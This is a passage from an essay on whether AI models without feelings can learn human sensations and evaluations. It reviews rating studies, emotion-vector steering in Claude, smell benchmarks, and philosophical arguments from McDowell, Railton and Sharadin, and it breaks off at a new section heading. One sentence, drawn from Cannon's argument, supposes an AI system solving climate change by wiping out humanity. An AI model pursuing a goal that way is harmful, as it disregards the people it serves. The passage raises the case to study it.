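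Training on images appeared to help. GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone. The more closely a quality was related to vision in the human ratings, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. This relationship explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. The gains extended to touch, perhaps because people can often see how something would feel. But the comparison cannot establish that images caused the improvement, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images, and OpenAI has not published the details.

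Errors about movement probably matter less for predicting preferences than errors about valence, and valence was among the qualities that GPT-4 matched best. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) also reports correlations of 0.9 or higher between GPT-4o and people on many emotional ratings of words and images, with weaker agreement on arousal. Models seem to learn very well from text that nausea is bad, but they may learn less about how agitated or exhausted it leaves someone, which also affects what that person chooses to do next.

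### Answering a question and raising the subject

The raters in these studies told the models exactly what to consider. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) examined whether language models ground concepts in a similar way to people without such instructions. Grounding connects a concept to something beyond other words, such as perception, action or feeling. A person who hears "art", for example, might think of a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe.

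Researchers asked 21 language models to list four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another language model sorted the answers into four categories: sensation and movement, emotion and internal states, social matters, and associations with other words. People had done the same task in an earlier experiment. If people respond to "grief" mostly with feelings and to "theory" mostly with related words, a model gets a high score only if its answers differ in the same way between the two nouns.

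The best model reached an average correlation of about 0.37 with people, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would reach 0.97 with each other. The models gave too many verbal associations and too few emotions and internal states. Larger and more capable models did no better. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26, while the small Qwen3 8B scored 0.37. The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people. The average correlation changed by only 0.014 when human coders, instead of a language model, sorted the answers of three leading models.

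A second experiment used different words and categories, and the best model reached 0.36 on abstract words, compared with 0.91 between groups of people. Models did better on concrete nouns, which were included as a control, and the researchers conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. But the best model still reached only 0.53 on the concrete nouns, compared with 0.92 for people. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the listing task. For example, a model that has learned to give helpful answers may treat a request for associations as a request for a definition.

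Chlapanis and colleagues also asked the same 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, including taste and smell, emotion, and movement of one's own body. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings. The paper's main text gives the ceiling set by human agreement as about 0.89, but an appendix calculates it as 0.78, so the model was either somewhat below the ceiling or almost level with it. By either figure, it came far closer than in the listing task.

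This experiment also updates the findings of Xu and colleagues, who tested models from 2023. On the five sensory dimensions, Llama 3.1 scored −0.16 with 8 billion parameters and 0.73 with 70 billion, and several leading models passed 0.85. Small models already scored fairly high on emotion and social content. Models still did poorly on movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.88 on the senses but only 0.12 on movement, and larger models were not consistently better. Disagreement among people can't explain such a low score, because the human ceiling was at least 0.62 on all 14 dimensions.

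Models can therefore contain information about feelings that they do not produce unprompted. The researchers found further evidence inside two of Google's Gemma models, where some internal features correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Strengthening a feature related to internal states made one model list 9.4% more properties of that kind. The researchers treat this as a check that they had identified the feature correctly, not as a way to make the model's associations human.

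These experiments used single words, but the same weakness could affect advice. If the woman's doctors asked her assistant how unpleasant a weekly day of nausea would be, it would probably give a sensible answer. But if they asked only for the main considerations, it might list costs, risks and survival rates and leave out what the sick days would be like. A checklist of bodily effects would easily fix this for familiar treatments. It would help less with the implant, because nobody has lived with the cold long enough to know which effects to list.

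### Emotion patterns inside Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied how emotion concepts affect the behaviour of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity as it processed the stories and averaged it for each emotion. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. The result for each emotion was a vector, a list of numbers that describes a direction in the network's activity.

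The vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user writes that he feels great and that his pain has gone after a dose of Tylenol, and asks for help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. In the later stages of processing, the vector for "terrified" became more active at the dangerous dose. The model's internal activity thus reflected a threat to the user's body that he did not mention. An assistant talking to Miller's anorexic girl would face a similar discrepancy between what she says and the danger to her body.

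The vectors' arrangement also resembled human judgments. Across 45 emotions, the main direction of variation correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and another direction correlated at 0.66 with their ratings of intensity. The researchers were not surprised, because simpler analyses of emotion words might produce the same arrangement.

To see whether the vectors affected choices, the researchers wrote 64 activities for the model, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked which of two activities the model would prefer, covering all 4,032 pairs, counting both orders, and compared how strongly it tended to answer A or B. They used these comparisons to calculate an Elo score for each activity. Elo scores come from chess and are essentially Bradley–Terry scores on another scale, where a 400-point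 lead normally means odds of ten to one. Being trusted scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374 and the fraud 583.

Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high scores (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have low ones (r = −0.74). The activities' content could have explained both the activations and the scores, so the researchers tested whether the vectors themselves affected preference. They added a vector to the network's activity while it processed only half of the activities, a technique called steering. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously tied with another would then be preferred 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% of the time with "hostile" added. Across 35 vectors, those more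 strongly correlated with preference also tended to have larger effects when added (r = 0.85).

This experiment measured the model's own stated preferences, so it provides no evidence on how accurately Claude predicts people's choices. It also doesn't establish whether the same vectors influence those predictions. An experimenter could test this by asking the model to predict choices that people had already made and checking whether steering made the predictions more or less accurate.

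Unlike hunger, which persists and grows until a person eats, the emotion vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage. If a text describes a calm person, then an angry one, and then returns to the first, the vector for "calm" becomes active again. The researchers looked for a pattern that continuously represented a speaker's emotional state but did not find a convincing one. A language model may not need such a pattern to keep track of what someone felt, because it can look back at earlier text. But nothing in these results corresponds to the growing deficit that gives food its value in Keramati and Gutkin's theory.

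### Having information, using it and feeling

Having information about a feeling, using that information without being asked, and having the feeling are three different things. The rating studies provide good evidence that models have the information, but the listing experiments show that they often fail to use it unprompted. In the Claude experiment, emotional information affected the model's choices even though the questions did not mention emotions. Whether a model uses what it has learned therefore depends on the task, and success in one setting does not reliably predict success in another.

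None of this evidence shows that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that is modelled on how people act when they feel an emotion and is driven by internal representations of emotion concepts, and they state that this does not imply subjective experience. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. The comparison is limited because an actor can draw on memories of feeling fear.

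*The Pain Axis* (2026) reports a direction associated with statements about pain in 25 openly available models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. It defines pain broadly, including grief and humiliation, as an internal state that typically leads to avoidance and disrupts other activity. The paper treats suffering separately because suffering plausibly requires consciousness, so a model could have a pain-like state in this functional sense without suffering.

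*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that several language models give up points in a game to avoid options described as painful, and give up more when the described pain is worse. It reports that the intensity of the pain can be read from a model's internal activity. For verbal descriptions, this works best early in the processing, plausibly because words from "mild" to "excruciating" already form an ordered scale. A model could use that order to choose consistently without representing how much worse excruciating pain is than mild pain. Someone deciding whether to accept a treatment needs to know that difference.

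Asking the model doesn't settle what is going on inside it either. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments that artificially introduced a pain state into language models. The state changed the models' behaviour and remained detectable where they formed their answers, and a model could be trained to name it without error. Without such training, the models reported it at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched control conditions. A model's statement that it feels no pain is therefore weak evidence about which internal states are influencing it. A model that has read many descriptions of pain can also produce a convincing one without being in any such state.

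For the woman's doctors, feeling matters only if it gives a model better information or helps the model use that information better. Whether a lack of feeling is a barrier in principle is a separate dispute.

### Predicting smell, taste and beauty

Judgments of actual smells and foods are closer to everyday preferences than ratings of words are. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 model configurations on 1,010 questions about smell. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 64.4% overall. Models were good at judging whether a molecule smells at all, with a top score of 92%.

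In one task that bears directly on preference, the models had to say which of two molecules people had rated as more pleasant. All 21 configurations scored between 70% and 75%, while guessing would score 50%. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest overall, scored 72.0% and the strongest overall scored 74.3%, so greater general ability brought almost no improvement. Perhaps there is little more to learn from text about how pleasant obscure chemicals smell. Noise in the human ratings may also have limited the scores, since the two molecules' ratings could differ by as little as 10 points on a 100-point scale.

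Makri and colleagues asked every question twice, once with the molecule's name and once with a line of text describing its structure. Structure matters because a molecule and its mirror image can smell quite different, as with carvone, where one form smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. Every model configuration scored better with names, by about 7 percentage points on average, and the researchers conclude that models rely mainly on associations between words. The strongest models lost much less without the name, and several kept over 95% of their score. They may be reasoning from structure to smell, or they may be recognising the molecule and recalling what people have written about it.

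The models also had to judge how similar two mixtures smell, choosing from four possible answers, and the best score was 35%. They judged similarity by how many molecules the mixtures shared. For mixtures that smell similar, their accuracy was about 85% when the mixtures shared many molecules and almost zero when they shared few. This shortcut is similar to a reward model's reliance on a polite tone.

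*TasteBench* (2026) describes a specialised network, rather than a language model, that predicts smells from molecular structure. On 400 molecules it had not encountered, its predictions were closer to the average of a human panel than the median panellist's were. A system without a sense of smell can therefore predict how new substances smell if it has suitable data on structures and human responses. The woman's case is harder because both her body and her situation have changed, whereas only the molecules were new in this test.

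*What can large language models do for sustainable food?* (2025) has models predict how 100 people who eat both meat and plants would compare two products in a blind tasting, based on the products' ingredients and nutrition facts. The predictions can be checked against real tasting panels. Such tests need many products to be informative. The sweetness comparison has 28 pairs, and a model that guessed would get 18 or more right about 9% of the time. *TasteBench* extends this work by having systems rank foods using information about their molecules.

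*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) found that a model can predict judgments of beauty well while misdescribing the bodily sensations that go with them. The researchers took 347 images that more than 500 people had already rated and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash how beautiful each image was, which emotions it evoked and how strongly they associated it with each of seven parts of the body.

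The models' average beauty ratings correlated very closely with people's, although they were about 1.3 points higher on a nine-point scale. Even so, the models' average was closer to the human average than a typical individual's rating was. The models also linked beauty to emotions in broadly the same way people did, but their reports of bodily sensations differed. People who found an image beautiful tended to report sensations in the upper abdomen, and beauty was not significantly related to sensations anywhere else in the body. Many model configurations lacked this link and instead associated beauty with less sensation in the hands and feet. For exciting images, people reported sensations only in the lower abdomen, while the models often reported them throughout the body.

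Abe and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain too little about these sensations, or that later training may have altered the models' answers. Either way, the models predicted the average rating without an accurate account of the sensations. They may need one to predict the ratings of someone whose sensations have changed. A correlation cannot prove that the abdominal feeling contributes to the judgment, but if it does, an illness that dulled the feeling could change what the person finds beautiful, and these models would have no basis for predicting the change.

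### Memorised ratings

The models may have seen the answers during training, because the Glasgow and Lancaster norms are public and companies train language models on much of the public internet. Xu and colleagues repeated part of their test with other sets of ratings and mostly got similar results, but they chose those sets partly because they were public too. The repetition makes it less likely that the results depended on the wording of the questions, but it cannot rule out memorisation.

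Memorised answers would make models look more human, so they could explain some of the good results but not the poor results on movement or in the listing task. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) compared how GPT-4o-mini and humans organise English words by sense and movement. The correlation between the two was 0.19 before any further training. After training on English ratings alone, it was 0.72 on a separate set of words. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English correlation to 0.58, so the model had not simply stored answers for particular English words.

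The gains depended on the form of the task, however. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers about the senses instead of numerical ratings, its ratings improved only slightly, and its ratings for interoception were no better than the original model's. A developer could therefore train a model to rate bodily experience very well and find that it was no better at answering a patient's question.

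Memorisation is probably not the whole explanation. Chlapanis and colleagues took their ratings of movement and of the senses from the same published data. A model that had memorised the data should have done well on both, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.88 on one and 0.12 on the other. The Tylenol test did not use published ratings, and the "terrified" vector's response depended on combining the number with the rest of the message. Researchers could run a stronger test by collecting new ratings after a model's training had ended and comparing its predictions with them.

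### From ratings to choices

A more serious limitation is that word ratings don't show what people would choose in a particular situation. "Nausea" has one average valence in the norms, but people accept nausea to treat cancer, travel by sea or have a baby. A single rating for "salt" would likewise fail to capture the reversal in the salt-starved rats.

Ratings also don't show how much of one sensation a person would accept to avoid another. Suppose people give both "cold" and "nausea" 2 out of 9 for pleasantness, and a model reproduces both numbers. The woman's doctors still would not know whether four degrees of warmth are worth a day of nausea each week. They would need to know how much worse each sensation gets the longer it lasts, whether she would get used to it and what it would stop her from doing. A model may have learned something about all of these from patients' accounts, but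 tests of single words do not measure it. Tests on choices between treatments come closer to measuring it.

Averages also hide differences between people. In the beauty study, a person's ratings typically differed more from another person's than from a model's. Predicting the average is therefore a sensible way to guess a stranger's opinion. But *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* reports that the models' ratings varied much less than people's, so a model could match the average closely and still misjudge anyone with unusual tastes. The woman's assistant can use years of her messages and decisions to correct for this. If she once gave up a medicine she needed because it made her queasy, that is probably a better guide to how she would feel about the warming treatment than the average rating of "nausea".

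## Whether a learner without human feelings can pick up the pattern of human evaluation

Suppose a friend visits the woman after her operation and jokes that she always was a cold fish. People who know them both would probably agree on whether the joke was affectionate or cruel, although none of them has ever heard a joke about a body at 33 degrees. The woman's assistant has read countless jokes and people's reactions to them, but it has never found one funny or hurtful. The philosopher John McDowell gave a reason to think this matters when he argued in "Non-cognitivism and rule-following" (1981) that someone outside a community's way of evaluating things may be unable to learn its evaluative words well enough to apply them to new cases.

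McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivists, who hold that value judgments express attitudes rather than state facts. They typically divide the use of a word such as "cruel" into noticing some feature of an act, such as that it causes pain for fun, and disapproving of it. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that they conclude people could master such words without evaluating anything, just by learning to spot the feature. McDowell was not writing about machines, but an AI system that identified cruelty without minding it would be a learner of this kind. He denied that noticing and disapproving can always be separated.

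### Why an outsider might fail

Acts can be cruel in very different ways. One man kicks a dog, another stays silent when his wife asks if he still loves her, and a third gives a bottle of whisky to a colleague who has just stopped drinking. Two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other respect, a principle philosophers call supervenience. McDowell pointed out that cruel acts may still have nothing in common that an observer could describe without evaluating them. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes McDowell's remark that seeing why "just those things belong together may essentially require understanding the supervening term", which here is "cruel". Philosophers call a concept shapeless if the things it applies to share no feature that can be described without evaluating them.

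Applied to a machine, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone who has mastered the word "cruel" can apply it correctly to new cases, as well as repeat verdicts on old ones.
2. Cruel acts may have nothing in common that anyone could describe without evaluating them.
3. If so, a learner that relied on such descriptions would misjudge new cases, however many past verdicts it had seen.
4. To do better, it would have to see the point of calling these acts cruel, as people who share the evaluative outlook do.
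5. Seeing that point requires human responses, such as pity for the victim.
6. A machine without feelings lacks these responses.
7. Such a machine may therefore be unable to apply "cruel" to new cases as people do.

The idea that extending a concept to new cases depends on human responses comes from readings of Ludwig Wittgenstein. He imagined a pupil who has learned to add 2 and writes the series correctly up to 1,000, but then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The pupil thinks he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit both the teacher's rule and a rule of adding 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that. McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, observes that people naturally think of meaning as a kind of contract, in which learning a word commits them to using it in certain ways. The pupil's mistake raises the question of how finite training could have settled the terms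 of that contract.

Evaluative words leave even more room for such mistakes. Suppose we describe each act by 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the victim is present and whether anyone laughs. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible kinds of act. If a learner has seen verdicts on 10,000 of them, those verdicts don't logically determine the verdict on any of the others. To generalise, the learner must already tend to treat some cases as alike.

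The American philosopher Stanley Cavell remarked that nothing guarantees that people will extend a word to new situations in the same way. He suggested that when they do, it is largely because they share human responses, including a sense of what is funny and what is outrageous. Conant (2005), in *Stanley Cavell's Wittgenstein*, quotes Cavell's view that Wittgenstein wanted "to put the human animal back into language". On this view, the woman's friends agree about the joke because they laugh and wince at similar things, and they don't need a definition of cruelty.

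Cavell's remark may well explain how people come to agree, but it does not show that this is the only way to reach the same verdicts. A pocket calculator continues the pupil's series correctly without any sense of what would be natural to write next. However, it can do so because engineers built in the rule, and nobody has a rule for deciding what is cruel.

The claim that cruel acts have no describable feature in common is also weaker than it may seem. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature and says he does not know whether it is true. McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against the idea. Väyrynen adds that many non-evaluative words would be shapeless in the same sense. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, give the example of tin openers, which are physical objects that physics has no way of grouping together.

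A learner that knew only the masses and shapes of objects might never work out which ones were tin openers. If it also knew what people do with tins, the task would be easy. Language models have this kind of advantage with cruelty, because they learn from text that contains the word "cruel" and people's reasons for using it, as well as neutral descriptions. McDowell could reply that a model might imitate how people use the word without understanding it, but that would matter to the woman only if it led to mistakes in cases the text did not cover.

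### A pattern that nobody can state

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, start from how moral judgments change with new information. We hear that someone has broken a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. We then learn she had to break it to save a life, and change our minds. Later we learn that many more people died because she broke it, and return to our first judgment. All these facts are ordinary descriptions, and other people can follow how each one changes the verdict.

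Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that evaluative words must track some pattern in the descriptive facts. Their argument, as Tsu (2012) sets it out in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, is that people don't live long enough to learn a word by meeting every case it applies to, yet after enough examples they can usually tell whether something new is a game, or whether an act is wrong. They think the best explanation is that the examples share a pattern people have learned to recognize, even if it is enormously complex and nobody can put it into words.

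Wittgenstein had used games to suggest the opposite. He thought they have no single feature in common and only resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family. For example, chess and poker are both contests, poker and patience are both card games, and patience and bouncing a ball off a wall are both solitary pastimes. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would answer that all four share the more complicated feature of being a contest, a card game or a solitary pastime.

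Someone who knows the three features can check whether a new activity has any of them, while a list of four games gives no guidance about a fifth. This answers the objection that such a pattern makes having something in common trivial, since any four things share the feature of being one of those four. The real pattern would have to be much more complicated, because reading a novel is also a solitary pastime and is not a game.

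The pattern also has to be something people could learn. Supervenience guarantees that a complete table of possible acts and their verdicts would contain no contradictions. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports general agreement that such a table would not be a set of moral principles, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing. The argument from how people learn words implies something stronger, a pattern compact enough to learn from examples.

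Moral particularists, who doubt that morality depends on principles, point out that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the funniness of a remark may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. A learner that gives funniness a fixed weight will therefore get some cases wrong, but there may still be a pattern. In the rat experiments, the taste of salt also counted for the lever or against it, and the reversal followed a fairly simple rule that included the rats' sodium levels.

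Tsu reports a different objection from the philosopher Jay Garfield. Because human minds are limited, Garfield argued, people could learn a common feature only if it were short and clear. Nobody has produced a convincing one even for "game". Tsu concludes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith still need to explain how people pick up a complex pattern that they cannot express, and that scepticism is justified until they do.

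### What trained networks add

Neural networks now provide part of that explanation. A network trained on labelled pictures of cats can recognise cats in new pictures, although nobody can state the rule it uses. Sharadin (2024), in *Morality first?*, notes that training a system to recognise violations of people's rights would produce the same kind of black box. So a finite learner can acquire a pattern too complex to put into words. Garfield's demand for a short, clear feature was too strict for machines, and probably for human brains as well.

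This doesn't show that cruelty has such a pattern, because cruelty might differ from cats in this respect. The best evidence would be a network that judged new acts as people do, using only descriptions without evaluative words. The network's calculation would itself be a finite rule for applying "cruel", at least across the cases tested. But the network could be relying on the sense of relevance of whoever wrote the descriptions. A writer who reports that a man laughed while his wife cried has already picked out details that matter to cruelty and omitted others, such as the weather and the colour of the curtains.

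In *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon treats relevance as the central problem. He argues that most existing approaches try to define the right goal for an AI system or have the system work it out. But a system that does not find the same things relevant as people do might solve climate change by eradicating humanity. Cannon draws on enactivism, a school of cognitive science that holds that what an agent finds relevant depends on its body and its interactions with its surroundings. He concludes that AI systems would share our sense of relevance to the extent that they were the same kind of being as us, which includes having bodies. He also recognises a trade-off, because people want AI partly for the ways it differs from them.

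The climate example doesn't show that a system needs a body to know what people find relevant. Human writing makes it clear that people object to their own extinction. A system that chose extinction as the solution might know this and give the objection no weight. Cannon's point is stronger for bodily facts that people rarely write down.

Jokes would be a good way to test whether feelings are necessary, because people keep inventing new kinds. Researchers could train a learner on people's verdicts about which jokes are cruel, leaving out all jokes about medical implants, and then test it on those. Suppose two people typically agree on 85% of familiar jokes and 80% of implant jokes, and the learner agrees with people on 85% of the familiar ones. If applying "cruel" to new cases requires human responses, the learner's agreement with people should fall well below 80% on the implant jokes, perhaps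 to 60%, and training it on more familiar jokes should not help much. If the descriptive pattern is there and the learner has found it, it should score close to 80%, and its mistakes should resemble ordinary disagreements between people.

The learner's score on familiar jokes could not show whether it had picked up the pattern of human evaluation. It might have learned only that jokes are usually cruel when the target is ill and the person telling them is healthy. That rule could fit nearly every hospital joke in the training data, but it would also label the friend cruel for calling the woman a cold fish, though she may have been longing for someone to stop being solemn.

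The implant jokes would be more informative, but both sides could still explain away an unwelcome result. If the learner did well, McDowell's defenders could argue that it had absorbed human responses from its training data and was no longer a complete outsider. If it did badly, defenders of Jackson, Pettit and Smith could blame a shortage of examples, since they claim only that a pattern exists, not that any particular data set reveals it. It would be harder to blame the data if the learner kept failing as its examples became more varied, while people who had never met anyone with an implant still agreed with one another.

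### Learning about feelings without having them

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, argues that a machine could become sensitive to ethical concerns without having human emotions. He defines this sensitivity as a reliable ability to detect ethically relevant features of situations and people and respond to them appropriately. People often do this by imagining themselves in someone else's position and feeling some of what that person feels. Railton suggests that a machine could instead infer a person's internal state from her behaviour, without having to relive her experience, and then give her goals weight for their own sake when it chooses what to do. He points out that governments and companies already pursue values and keep commitments, although they have no feelings.

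Railton's analogy is a line of French poetry, "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" He expects that an intelligent system that felt no nostalgia could still translate it as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" rather than "Where are the snows of previous years?", because it could represent what the words mean and how English speakers use them.

The example is less favourable to machines than it looks. The poet Dante Gabriel Rossetti coined "yesteryear" in the nineteenth century to translate this line. A system that has read his translation, or later writers who borrowed the word, can get the answer right by following them. To match Rossetti, it would have had to recognise that the existing English words were inadequate and invent a better one. A learner without human feelings might be able to repeat such judgments long before it could make a new one itself.

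Railton also compares ethical learning with how infants learn language. Many linguists once thought that children must be born with a grammar, because they hear a limited amount of speech and receive little explicit teaching, yet learn to understand endless new sentences. Railton replies that infants get far more out of experience than these linguists assumed. They constantly form expectations and correct those that turn out to be wrong. Within weeks of birth, they distinguish speech from other sounds. By nine months they can recognise other people's goals from their behaviour, and by 12 to 16 months they can connect those goals with the means people use to reach them.

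Other people are the most important part of an infant's surroundings, so she has a strong reason to learn what they want and feel. This learning goes beyond imitation. Railton reports that children of three or four question an authority's rules if they think the rules are unfair or cause inappropriate harm. He suggests that machines might use similarly general methods to learn the ethical structure of human interactions. Training a language model to predict text creates a similar pressure to learn what people want and feel.

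But an infant, unlike McDowell's outsider, has been hungry and frightened herself, and Railton allows that she may start by using her own mind as a model for other people's. She later learns that others can want and believe different things. Her progress shows that general learning methods can correct this starting point, but it doesn't show that a learner could do without it. A language model has no hunger or fear to start from, though it learns from far more words than any child could hear or read. Evidence from children cannot show whether the extra words make up for the missing experience.

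Railton cites research indicating that psychopaths have serious difficulty with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves and others. He takes this to suggest that ethical sensitivity and general intelligence develop together, so that a highly capable system could not easily lose one and keep the other. But psychopaths also tend to feel less fear and sympathy than other people, and a defender of the outsider argument could say this is why they learn ethics badly. Neither reading transfers easily to machines, because a human brain that develops without its usual emotional responses may have trouble that a system designed to work without them would avoid.

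### Whether cruelty can be learned on its own

Even if a machine can learn human evaluation without feelings, it may not be able to learn that evaluation one part at a time. Sharadin criticises what he calls the Morality First strategy, in which developers try to make AI systems sensitive to moral values before turning to other kinds of value, such as humour. He points out that early work on human feedback focused on making models helpful, harmless and honest, which are arguably all moral virtues. He compares this with face recognition systems that performed badly on black people's faces, partly because developers had not trained them on diverse enough data.

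Sharadin argues that values change one another as well as compete. If they only competed, the strategy might still make sense, because a developer could teach a system about cruelty and humour separately and add a rule for balancing them later. But a very funny joke can become funnier when we learn that its target is a terrible person, and less funny if the target is someone everybody loves. Similarly, he thinks that a system cannot represent what is morally bad about an instance of mockery unless it also represents how funny the mockery is.

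Suppose the cold-fish joke scores 6 for humour and −4 for hurtfulness, for a total of +2. The same words might score 8 and −1, for a total of +7, from a friend who has teased the woman for 20 years, and 2 and −8, for a total of −6, from a colleague who dislikes her. A learner that had fixed the scores for the words in advance could not correct them by changing how it weighed humour against hurt. It would need to know about the speaker's relationship with her before scoring either quality.

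Sharadin considers it a serious possibility that values are connected in this way throughout, though he does not claim to prove it, and he warns that developers take a risk by ignoring it. The problem probably affects narrow moral data sets more than a language model's initial training data, which mixes jokes, sermons, restaurant reviews and quarrels. It could return when developers fine-tune the model, if labellers mark an answer as harmful without recording that it was also funny, or that the person who asked for it understood the joke.

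A learner without feelings could in principle pick up the connections between values from sufficiently varied examples. Sharadin mentions a separate worry that grasping some values may require acquaintance, or first-hand experience. For example, it is hard to imagine fully appreciating how delicious a piece of chocolate is without tasting it. He puts little weight on this worry because it depends on a controversial view of value. The worry also matters less for a system that only has to predict whether someone will enjoy the chocolate.

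Sharadin thinks human feedback is also limited because its success depends on whether the people giving it judge correctly. He compares a system that can weigh objects with one that can be taught any opinion about their weight. A model trained on labellers' verdicts about cruelty is like the second system. If the labellers have never thought about jokes mocking implant patients, the model may accurately reproduce their first reactions, including those they would take back after talking to a patient.

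A perfect understanding of the values at stake would not settle what to do, either. Two people may agree that a joke is funny, hurtful and politically useful, and still disagree about whether to tell it. Sharadin concludes that developers must either decide how to trade off such values or let users decide. The woman's assistant would likewise need evidence of how she chooses when she cannot have both comfort and independence.

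### The pattern and the data needed to find it

Whether human evaluation follows a pattern is the easiest of these questions to answer, at least for the verdicts people actually give. Human brains are finite physical systems that produce those verdicts from what people see and hear. Even Cavell's explanation implies a regularity, since people who share responses will tend to react to the same acts in the same way. The regularity may lie mainly in the people rather than in the acts, but someone predicting verdicts can use it either way. McDowell doubted that there is a pattern in correct verdicts, which may differ from the ones people give, and those doubts are harder to dismiss.

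A pattern can exist without being learnable from the available data. A good cipher follows an exact rule, but someone who has only the coded messages may never discover it. The pattern of human evaluation is probably easier to discover, since children learn much of it. But people have recorded their judgments on some subjects far more often than on others, so a learner could master ordinary teasing and still have almost no data on jokes about a body at 33 degrees.

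Whether a learner can find the pattern without sharing people's responses may depend on how many examples it has. Someone who winces at humiliation might need only a few examples to learn how her new colleagues use the word "cruel", because she can judge most cases by her own reactions, while a learner without those reactions might need millions to apply the word the same way. That many examples may exist for common subjects, and models trained on text already closely match people's judgments of how pleasant or unpleasant most words are. The lack of feeling is therefore likely to matter most where examples are scarce.

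An AI has the fewest examples to learn from when it comes to the woman's new life, but her friends have also lost part of their advantage there. They know what it is to be teased, and they have all been cold for an afternoon, but none of them knows how a joke about the cold sounds to someone who will never be warm again. No other patient has the implant, so they have no one else to ask.

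## Giving a learner bodily signals or needs of its own

The woman's friends have at least been cold for an afternoon, which her assistant never has. Developers could try to make up for this by recording how people's bodies react and training the assistant on the recordings, which would give it better evidence about people but no feelings. Or they could build a machine that depends on something it can run short of, hoping that having needs would help it understand people's needs, or even care about them.

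### A reward learned from drivers' pulses

*Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) used bodily signals to train a simulated car. When people are startled or afraid, their bodies divert blood from the fingers and toes to the muscles and vital organs, so each heartbeat sends a smaller wave of blood into the fingertip. An optical sensor can measure the change. In one recording, the waves began to shrink before the driver hit a wall, so the sensor gave some warning of the crash.

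Four people with at least seven years' driving experience wore the sensor on one finger while each drove through a virtual maze for about 20 minutes, looking for the exit. The researchers matched each of 101,734 video frames with the size of the pulse wave at that moment, on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on the first three-quarters of each recording to predict the size of the wave from the frame alone, and tested it on the rest. A network trained on data from all four drivers had a typical error of 0.115, compared with about 0.325 for random guesses. It tended to predict small waves when the car was close to a wall or turning in a tight space.

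After that the car could learn with no driver attached, because the network's prediction became part of its reward:

total reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Suppose that driving fast through a gap earns 1 for speed but has a predicted pulse of 0.2, while slowing down earns 0.5 and has a predicted pulse of 0.8. If λ is 1, only speed counts, so driving fast earns a total of 1 and slowing down earns 0.5. If λ is 0.25, driving fast earns 0.4 and slowing down earns 0.725, so the car should slow down.

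The researchers gave the car three tasks: keeping up its speed, getting as far as possible from the start, and reaching a goal. The car lost 10 points if it collided with something, and the attempt ended. Over 10 training runs, it learned all three tasks faster with a suitable mixture of rewards than with either reward alone, and intermediate values of λ such as 0.25 worked best. When λ was very low, the car hardly moved, which kept it safe.

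The researchers tested whether the network had learned only to judge the distance to the nearest wall. They replaced its prediction with a reward calculated from the exact distance, and the car did worse. They believe the network had also learned to recognize other dangers, such as taking a turn too fast. But they tried only one distance formula, and a better one might have worked as well as the network's prediction.

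McDuff and Kapoor suggest that a bodily response can serve as an informed guess about how a new situation will turn out. People flinch at dangers that have never hurt them, and a learner might acquire some of that foresight. But they tested the network only on later parts of drives through the same maze. This is weak evidence of how it would perform on a motorway, and even weaker evidence of how it would perform in a situation that has never frightened anyone.

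### Reading approval from a face

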